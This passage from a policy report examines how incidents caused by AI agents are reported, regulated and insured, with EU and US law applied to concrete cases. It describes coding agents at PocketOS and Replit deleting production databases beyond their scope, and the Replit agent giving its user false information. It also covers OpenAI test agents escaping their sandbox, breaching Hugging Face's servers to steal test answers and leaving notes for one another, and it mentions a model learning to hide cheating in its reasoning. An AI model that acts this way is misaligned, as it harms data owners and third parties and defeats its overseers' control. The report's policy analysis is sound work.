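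Railway's repair was also narrower than Crane wanted. He called for confirmations that an agent cannot complete alone, tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored away from the data, and published recovery times. Railway now has a file-deletion command that does not run for an AI agent, according to its reference pages. But its guide to database backups still warned in August 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, so the delay gives customers time to notice a mistake but no independent copy.

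It also did not protect anyone who used a different host. In July 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described an agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### Five reporting laws

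The table applies five laws to the two accidents. Both PocketOS and SaaStr, whose founder lost the Replit database, are American, so the European laws may not have applied to them. The last two columns assume that each company had enough European business to come under those laws.

| Law | What triggers a report | In force at the time? | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
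| GDPR | Loss or exposure of personal data that puts people at risk | Yes | Probably a record only | PocketOS would have to tell the rental companies, and they might have to tell an authority |
| American state breach laws | Someone accesses or obtains certain personal information without authorisation | Yes | Generally no | Generally no |
| NIS2 | A significant incident at a mainly medium-sized or large organisation in a listed sector | Yes, where countries had adopted it | Probably no | Probably no |
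| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | No, from 2 August 2026 | No | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident in a digital product | No, from 11 September 2026 | No | No |

The GDPR came closest to covering the two incidents. Both databases held personal data, which includes a business contact's name and job. At Replit, briefly losing a contact list in a demonstration app put nobody at much risk. At PocketOS, the rental companies decided how to use their customers' data, so PocketOS would have had to inform those companies. As with Atlassian in 2022, each company would then have had to judge separately whether a missing booking posed a risk to the customer.

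The state breach laws probably did not apply to the PocketOS incident, because the agent destroyed the rental records without passing them to anyone. The agent did use a token in a way nobody had authorised, though, and rental records may include driving licence numbers, which many of these laws protect.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes NIS2's broad definition of an incident, which includes any event that compromises the availability or integrity of stored data. Both deletions did that, but PocketOS was probably too small to have to report. Railway, as a cloud company, might have been covered, but its service was still running and had carried out a valid command for one customer. A host could therefore delete many customers' databases one at a time without any single deletion reaching the reporting threshold.

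### The AI Act's serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of the five that deals specifically with accidents caused by AI systems. It obliges the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to report serious incidents. These are failures that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
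- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider has up to 15 days to report, or ten after a death and two after a disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. It must then investigate, and it may not change the system in a way that could affect the search for causes until it has told the authority. Replit announced a redesign three days after its accident, so a rule like this could matter in practice.

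However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. Some of these are AI components of products already covered by safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the others as systems for sensitive uses such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A general coding agent belongs to neither group, even if it can delete a database.

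Both accidents also happened too early for Article 73, which applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed most of the other duties for high-risk systems. These now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. The postponement covers most of the duties in the Act's third chapter, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so the reporting duty seems to have started on time, but it is unclear how much effect it can have before the rules for high-risk systems apply.

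If the Act had been in force and had covered coding agents, the hardest question would have been whether deleting data is serious harm to property. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the relevant factors are whether the owner can still use the property, whether anyone can restore it, and how the loss affects people's livelihoods. The damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, which is hard to apply to a booking database that nobody bought. The guidance mentions lost records only as an example of irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, and only when nobody can reliably restore them. Railway restored PocketOS's data, but on 25 April nobody knew whether it could, and the guidance asks for an initial report when it is unclear whether a disruption to infrastructure is irreversible.

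The duty does not cover near misses. The Commission wants only serious incidents reported, so that authorities do not receive reports that need no action. That concern is reasonable, but the exclusion means that an agent could delete a hospital's test database by mistake without anyone having to report it.

Who receives a report would depend on who made the model. The EU's AI Office now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and receives their serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If coding agents were classified as high-risk, Anthropic would report an accident with its own agent to the AI Office, while Cursor would report an accident involving the same model to a national authority. The two regulators would have to share reports to notice a fault in the model. Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful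 models have separately had to report serious incidents, but the definition is the same, so it is equally unclear whether deleted data counts.

The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of digital products, is the newest of the five. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. An incident can count if it damages the product's ability to protect important data, even without an attacker. The act mainly covers products that people buy or install, so it fits Cursor better than Replit or Railway, which are online services. But Cursor could argue that its product's security never failed, because the agent used a working token and the data was on another company's servers.

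### Posts, press and volunteer databases

No law required anyone to report either accident, and the public learned about both from the person who had suffered the loss. Crane's post led some other customers to take precautions. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum linked to the post and asked what Railway would change. Another user had already added a second kind of backup after reading the post, and someone who appears to work for Railway confirmed the new two-day delay.

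Social media is quick, but it favours people with an audience and a dramatic story. Crane published the agent's apology, which listed the rules it had broken, and the press repeated it widely. The apology is weak evidence of the cause, as is the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April had no apology to publish and received one reply on a support forum.

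Public databases of AI incidents largely share the strengths and weaknesses of the press. The AI Incident Database records the PocketOS deletion through a news article. The OECD runs a similar monitor. The AI-generated summary in its entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), mentions significant data loss but not the recovery, which Crane announced on the date of the entry. These databases can still show that a type of accident keeps happening, but they are less useful for finding out why, because the evidence is usually in private logs.

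### What a report should contain

Two studies try to establish which evidence matters. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and divides the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the task, for example an unclear request or a tool with too much access. Cognitive errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The table applies the three kinds to PocketOS.

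| Kind of cause | Possible example at PocketOS | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Cursor's guardrails did not recognise a destructive command | Cursor's code and documentation |
| Contextual factor | The token could delete any volume in the account | Railway's token settings and its log of commands |
| Cognitive error | The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging | The model's reasoning and actions before the command |

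An investigator would want the agent's reasoning from before the deletion, because the confession came afterwards. That record is imperfect too. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, and the model learned to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in every report from what companies should keep and hand over if an investigator asks. This is sensible, since most incidents do not justify a search through private conversations and source code. But the evidence about PocketOS was probably spread among PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, so none of them could have written a complete report alone, and someone would need the authority to ask all four for it.

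The second study, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), draws on 23 experts from universities and industry. It deals with attacks on agents, but suggests that its description of an agent could also be used for accidents. It calls for a record of the whole sequence of steps, including messages, reasoning, memory and every use of a tool. It also recommends identifying whose identity the agent used for each action, and comparing the freedom the agent's designers intended with the freedom it actually had. Both points would have been useful at PocketOS, where the agent was supposed to be working in staging and used a token meant for web domains.

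The experts also saw dangers in collecting so much. A detailed report could expose personal data or trade secrets, and an attacker might cause an incident just to force a competitor to disclose them. A compromised agent could also alter its own logs. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of free text. This protects privacy but could easily omit the details needed to fix the problem. "Excessive tool access" would describe thousands of incidents. Railway knew exactly what to repair because it learned that its website and command interface treated the same deletion differently.

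They do not specify which information should be compulsory. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months but does not list what to record about each use of a tool. Six months would usually be enough for an accidental deletion, because the owner soon notices the missing data.

### A proposal for independent investigation

*9 seconds*, by the former financial regulator mhsu2112, proposes investigating serious agent accidents the way the NTSB investigates air crashes. Its model is the NTSB's report on TWA Flight 514, which looked beyond the pilots and the controller to the system they worked in. Companies would first adopt common reporting practices. Industry regulators could then expect independent reviews of the worst accidents, and permanent investigating bodies might come later.

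mhsu2112 used two AI models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, to write a prototype report on PocketOS from public sources. It concludes that the agent sped up an accident that was already possible because of four existing weaknesses: a powerful, long-lasting token that the agent could access, a command that deleted data immediately, backups that were deleted with the original data, and a separate copy that was 90 days old.

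The deletion of 13 April supports this conclusion, since a customer apparently made the same mistake without an agent. But the conclusion understates the importance of the agent's behaviour. A person asked to fix a staging problem would probably not have searched other files for a token and then deleted a volume without checking what was in it. One of the two models that wrote the report came from Anthropic, which also made the model under investigation. A human investigator with that connection would have to declare it. The findings are provisional, as mhsu2112 acknowledges, because the investigation had no power to obtain private records.

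Such a body would provide better information but would not by itself solve the problem at Railway, since even the NTSB relies on the FAA to require changes. The most practical part of the proposal may therefore be the part about banks, whose supervisors can already insist on repairs. Banks would classify an agent by what it could do, whatever its supplier called it. PocketOS thought it had a development assistant confined to staging, but the agent could reach production, so a bank with the same arrangement would have to apply stricter controls.

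### The case against compulsory reports

There is a reasonable case for leaving commercial data loss out of reporting law. Nobody died in either accident, the data was recovered, and both vendors changed their products within days or weeks. A 24-hour reporting deadline would have taken time from Crane, who was rebuilding bookings by hand the day after the deletion. Pustozerova and colleagues also worry that paperwork could cause further failures.

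A broad duty would also produce many useless reports. In May 2026, danniel-porto complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's agent had erased a live database. Railway replied automatically that the screenshots showed the changes as discarded, so they had never taken effect. An authority would have to sort such false alarms from real losses. Even for medical devices, the FDA had a backlog of tens of thousands of malfunction reports in 1995.

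Contract law offers business customers another remedy. They can negotiate terms, ask for refunds, sue or change suppliers. Replit promised Lemkin a refund, and Crane consulted lawyers. A company that expects to pay for its mistakes already has a reason to prevent them, even if it doesn't have to report each one to the government.

This argument is good about compensation, although small customers usually have to accept standard terms that limit what they can recover. It is much weaker about preventing the next accident. Other customers learn nothing from a refund or a private settlement, as the hospitals that used the Therac-25 discovered. Many of the people affected also had no contract with the company that could have prevented the loss. The rental companies dealt with PocketOS, not with Railway or Cursor, and the travellers renting from them had probably never heard of any of the three.

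The objections about burden and trivial reports apply mainly to a duty on every customer. A narrower law could require hosts and agent makers to report when an automated command destroys live data and the customer cannot undo it, including cases where staff later recover the data. Customers like Crane would not have to report anything, and the false alarm of May 2026 would not count. Railway would have had to report the deletion of 13 April, which it already understood. An authority would then have known about the missing delay before the PocketOS accident, though it would have had at most eleven days to act.

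## The Hugging Face breach and reporting laws for frontier developers, July to December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report some incidents. These laws can cover OpenAI or Anthropic but not a hosting company like Railway. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Only California's law was in force at the time, and it arguably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

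### What the companies disclosed

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered the public models.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype could attack computer systems. It had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks and confined the models to an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) dates their entry to 9 July.

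OpenAI later published a technical report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report states that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations, and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August after testing a Claude model. Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, according to a letter US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent the company two days later.

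Google took longer to disclose its cases. The software developer Willison (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google had known since July of three cases in which its Gemini model got into real companies' systems, but disclosed them only when the newspaper asked in September. Google said the cases did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real. That explanation supports treating the cases as less serious, but it doesn't justify keeping them private, since other labs were searching their records for similar near misses that summer.

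Fortune traces the breach back to 7 May, when OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on tasks that should have been impossible in the test environment. The agents began to work together and leave messages for one another. A duty to report such behaviour could have given an outside authority nine weeks to ask questions before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, although OpenAI's staff had the same nine weeks and did not prevent the breach.

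### Three state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used in any later training. A company that has trained or started training one is a frontier developer. If its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has extra duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds.

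All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its output), or unauthorised copying or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
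- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

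| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time limit for a report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
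| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York, in the bill before final passage |
| First annual summary of incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York cut its penalties to a tenth of their original level in March 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

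Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to do so. Even for them, a $1 million penalty is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Cruise paid NHTSA more than that for omitting from its crash reports that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

The reports can be very short. California's form asks for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and a brief description, and asks whether it involved internal use of a model. The states exempt the reports from public records laws but may share them with other parts of government. Large developers must also send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

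Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have sent California its own report. But the state is only required to review reports from developers.

### Whether OpenAI had to report

Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach. Nobody was hurt and the known losses were far below $1 billion, which rules out the three kinds of incident that require actual harm. The remaining kind is deception by the model, which OpenAI had to report only if the breach met every part of the definition.

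The agents clearly bypassed OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents tried to pass their developer's test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July outsiders did not know whether they had tried to conceal what they did. The evidence for deception has become somewhat stronger since then. Fortune describes the agents' messages to one another as secret notes, and the agents could read credentials for one of OpenAI's monitoring tools. However, they may have written the notes only to divide up the work, and their access to the credentials does not show that they used them to hide anything.

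The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure how well the models could attack a set target in a controlled environment, not to find out whether they would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

Arnold and Llerena think the last part of the definition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. A breach that causes little financial loss and no injuries is far less severe than one that kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property. They also note that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so greater ability alone can't satisfy this requirement.

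This part may be a closer call than they suggest. The law requires increased risk, not actual harm, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The Hugging Face breach involved both. OpenAI called the breach "unprecedented" and said it implied that abilities previously seen in tests also apply in real-world settings. A regulator could quote this as evidence of increased risk. Even so, OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have advised that no report was necessary.

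More broadly, Arnold and Llerena argue that the definition requires a developer to know too much before reporting. Whether a model deceived anyone, or whether an incident indicates greater danger, often becomes clear only after an investigation, while a report is meant to tell an authority that there may be something to investigate.

OpenAI could have met the 15-day limit. It announced the breach publicly 12 days after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, and it published far more than California's form requires. It may also have voluntarily sent the state a report, but such reports are confidential, so the public can't tell. California's first annual summary may not reveal this either, because the state must anonymize the information.

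The incidents at Anthropic and Meta fall further outside the definition because the models did not have to subvert a control to reach the internet. In both cases, a misconfiguration in a test run with an outside company gave the model internet access, according to Anthropic and to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). An outside evaluator may be the first to notice such a mistake, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's law does not protect evaluators from retaliation for reporting.

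### Replit and PocketOS under the same definition

Ordinary accidents with coding agents fall far below the reporting threshold. Neither Replit nor PocketOS had trained a frontier model, so the only company that might have had to report was Anthropic, which made the models behind both agents. SB 53 became law after the Replit deletion and was in force by the time of the PocketOS deletion.

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", so a deleted database probably counts, a question that is harder to settle under the EU's rules on high-risk systems. But the damage would have to reach $1 billion. If the 100 hours of work at Replit were worth $200 an hour, the loss was $20,000, or 1/50,000 of that amount. The law also counts only damage from a single incident. If agents destroyed 100,000 databases in separate accidents, at $20,000 each, nobody would have to report any of them, even though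 the total loss would be $2 billion.

The Replit agent gave Lemkin false information, but the law covers only deception against the frontier developer. That developer was Anthropic, and Lemkin was a customer of Replit. At PocketOS, the agent bypassed the separation between the staging and live systems, which was PocketOS's control, not Anthropic's. Neither accident demonstrated an increased risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage.

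Robotaxi operators, by contrast, must report many minor crashes to NHTSA. California's legislators wanted SB 53 to inform them about possible catastrophes without burdening smaller companies, so it would be unfair to fault the law for not covering a lost booking database. But no other American law clearly covers one either.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to parts of the law every year from 2027. It must consider the definitions of a frontier developer and a frontier model, but it is not required to reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's new office can impose additional reporting requirements by regulation, so it could require reports of a breach like Hugging Face's without waiting for the legislature.

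### The European duty

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

The definition of a serious incident is the same as for high-risk systems, and it does not require 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. Stolen code and credentials might count as harm to property, but it is uncertain whether the harm was serious. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, specifically covers cyberattacks. Companies that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed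 it, but Meta refused.

OpenAI could still argue that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This argument is stronger for the prototype, which OpenAI said it never intended to release, than for a model that Europeans can already use. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could disagree about whether a laboratory test that accidentally continued on another company's servers counts as that.

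The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the breach. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. An investigation could establish how far the exemption for testing extends.

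### The federal framework and the September accord

Congress has not decided what counts as an AI incident, how companies should report one or who should investigate it. The Trump administration prepared its own framework for overseeing the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* describes an unusually private process in which the White House shared a draft with selected companies, which proposed changes, and then presented the final text at an early August meeting where attendees could not scan or photograph it.

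According to Axios' sources, the text contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. Hugging Face and OpenAI had announced such an incident in July. The sources do not address whether companies have to report incidents to the government in confidence. A duty to report confidentially would still be useful, as pilots' confidential reports to NASA are, but somebody would then have to publish the lessons.

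California, New York and Illinois can each let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules if the standard is at least substantially equivalent. If the framework did not require incident reports, it could not qualify, and developers would still have to follow the state rules.

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The accord's commitments are voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to report incidents. The deadlines Reuters reported in December concern internal safety teams, external auditors and standards for internal controls.

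Individual members of Congress can ask companies for information. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester raised concerns about how the company isolates models during tests, how it detects unusual behaviour, and who authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Meta's answers might be informative, but such letters go only to companies whose incidents are already public.

### Wider triggers and the objections to them

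Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on what the government and the public could learn from an incident. Developers would report an event that was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would count even if nobody was harmed. The Hugging Face breach would qualify on several of these grounds, and the behaviour in May might have qualified as unexpected.

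Their list of what an authority should find out is also much more detailed than the state forms, and includes how secure the test environment was, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long the company took to detect and stop the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. They want agencies to have the power to investigate when the company's first answers are not enough. At present, a company that volunteers such details invites more scrutiny than one that says little, as OpenAI's and Google's different approaches illustrate.

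Developers could object that broad reporting would take engineers away from containing an incident. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this drawback and would let companies file a simple notice at first and a full report after they have dealt with the problem. Companies would have to report only the most severe incidents urgently and could include the others in periodic reports. The evaluation group METR has argued that periodic reporting also removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a model's release.

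Periodic reports would be less useful for preventing an accident that is already developing. If reports were due every three months, a company that noticed the agents' behaviour on 7 May might not have had to mention it until early August, a month after the breach. A better rule would require a short notice within days when a model gets round a control, and leave less alarming behaviour for the quarterly report.

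Companies also have reason to fear that reports will reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The California legislature cited danger to public safety as a reason for exempting reports from the state's public records law. Arnold and Llerena support clear confidentiality rules, but they criticise state laws that restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models. A state emergency office may not have anyone who can assess an AI-driven cyberattack, while a federal agency might. Arnold and Llerena also want the government to be able to warn other companies that use vulnerable software. OpenAI told the supplier of one product about a flaw its agents had exploited, but none of the three state laws required it to do so.

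The hardest objection to answer is that mandatory reporting could discourage testing. Anthropic found its three incidents because it chose to search its old test records. If every discovery could lead to a penalty or a damaging headline, a company might search less thoroughly or run fewer dangerous tests. Current state laws already have a version of this problem, because they require developers to summarise any assessment they make of the risks of internal use, and a developer that makes none has nothing to summarise.

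Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting problems by not looking for them. They also propose letting companies submit some information in anonymous or combined form. Anonymity may offer little protection, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A promise like the FAA's, not to use a company's own report to punish it, might do more to encourage companies to search honestly. The promise should not cover false or incomplete reports, or it would protect a company that behaved as Cruise did.

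## Insurers and AI agents, 2025 to 2026

Insurers can require safer agents without waiting for a billion-dollar loss or a new law. They can make separate backups or restricted tokens a condition of cover, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor login after the ransomware losses of 2020 and 2021. But when the Replit agent deleted Lemkin's database in July 2025, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. By December 2026, many American insurers had prepared wording to exclude AI, and a few companies had started selling policies designed to cover it.

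### Silent cover and the new exclusions

A policy that neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses may still cover an AI loss that fits its general terms. Insurers call this silent AI cover. For example, the law firm Jones Day (2026) thinks a cyber or property policy may pay when an AI logistics system fails and interrupts a company's business. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports an estimate by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies. AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it has an interest in making conventional cover look inadequate.

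Silent cover does little for safety, because an insurer that has not considered agents will neither ask what an agent can delete nor charge a higher premium if it can delete everything.

Policy wording began to change in July 2025, the month of the Replit deletion, when the Insurance Services Office (ISO) published its generative AI exclusions. ISO, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy forms that most American insurers rely on. Insurers could attach the exclusions to policies from January 2026.

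The broadest form, CG 40 47, amends the commercial general liability policy, which pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. The form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. Insurers can instead use CG 40 48, which removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 is for separate policies on products and finished work.

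The exclusion defines generative AI as any machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", including text, images and code (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Every coding agent fits this definition. The insurer has to show only that the injury arose out of generative AI, not that AI was the main cause. If a builder uses AI only for one cost estimate on a job, the exclusion could still apply to a later claim that the estimate contributed to.

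W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April 2026, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the underlying figures, taken from an insurance marketplace: 4,078 state-level records by 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. These figures count filings with state regulators, and an insurer can file a form in many states without ever using it, so they don't show that the exclusion is on thousands of policies.

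*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026), from the Big “I”, an association of insurance agents, explains that insurers often file a form to have it available for risky customers. In Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

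State regulators can reject an exclusion but rarely did so in early 2026. The Big “I” puts the rejection rate below 1% and lists vague definitions and excessive breadth among the reasons for rejection. Some insurers outside the standard market had gone further than ISO by then. The Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion removes cover for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". On its face, that includes AI used by a supplier without the customer's knowledge.

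### Why insurers want to exclude AI

Insurers set prices from past losses, and they have few AI-related ones to use. In October 2026, Marsh's chief executive described claims as very limited. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses. Both can be true, because many losses are too small to claim for or fall outside the policy.

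Insurers also fear that one fault will produce many claims at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could approve thousands of defective items before anyone noticed.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 loss. The insurer should expect 100 claims a year, or $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be between $8 million and $12 million, and the insurer can set its premiums accordingly. Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance a year of a fault that hits every one of them. The average is still $10 million a year, but in practice the insurer pays nothing for decades and then owes $1 billion. An Aon executive told the Financial Times he thought the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but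 not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026).

Lam adds that without exclusions, an insurer might refuse to cover a business at all. This is a reasonable argument for making exclusion forms available, but a weaker one for attaching them to every policy.

The broker Marsh objects to broad AI exclusions in insurance policies. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, quotes Marsh's head of risk, Nick Studer, who argues that AI is often a new way for a familiar loss to happen, and that nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes. He accepts that other AI risks expose real gaps in existing products, which insurers could adapt.

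Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad. However, the Railway deletions support its argument. The customer who lost a database on 13 April 2026 used the same command as PocketOS's agent, but apparently did not use an agent. An insurer whose policy covered lost data but excluded AI would pay that customer and refuse PocketOS's claim.

### PocketOS under three ordinary policies

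Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers after the deletion, but he did not mention insurance. The table applies typical American policy wording to his company's losses.

| Policy | Losses it could cover | Clause that decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Claims by others for injury or damaged property | The definition of property damage, and the exclusion for lost data | No payment |
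| Cyber | PocketOS's own costs and lost income, and some claims by others | The definition of a security event | Uncertain |
| Technology errors and omissions | The rental companies' claims for financial loss | The definition of a covered error, and any AI exclusion | Payment, unless the policy excludes AI |

General liability insurance would not pay PocketOS for the weekend it lost, because it covers only claims by other people. The rental companies' claims would also fail, because the 2001 edition of the standard form defines property damage as damage to tangible property or loss of its use, and electronic data does not count as tangible under the form (quoted in Insurance Practice's *Section 10.7 Property Damage Liability*, 2015).

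The rental companies could also argue that their cars are tangible and that they could not use them normally without knowing who had booked them. But the standard policy also excludes damages that arise from lost data or an inability to access it, which would probably defeat this argument. A policy in the City of Everett's public records has this wording.

CG 40 47, the form that has attracted the most attention, would therefore have made little difference to PocketOS. It matters more when an agent causes physical damage, for instance by sending a wrong instruction to a machine. ISO has long had a separate form for lost-data liability, described in PropertyCasualty360's *Electronic Data Liability Coverage Form* (2015), so general liability insurers had deliberately left data out years before coding agents existed.

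A cyber policy is more promising because it can pay the customer's own costs, including lost income, but insurers wrote these policies mainly for attacks. Infosecurity Magazine points out that PocketOS's own agent used a valid token, so there was no attacker and possibly nothing to trigger the cover. PocketOS could argue that the access was unauthorised because it had created the token for web domains and assigned the agent to staging. The insurer could answer that both the tool and the token were the company's own.

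Some cyber policies also cover system failures that involve no attack. PocketOS would have had a better case under one of these, although the insurer might argue that Railway's system worked correctly when it executed the command. Cover for lost income typically starts after a waiting period of several hours, which the 30-hour outage in the OECD's record would probably have exceeded. The payment might still be small. Infosecurity Magazine describes $5 million of cyber cover that might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim.

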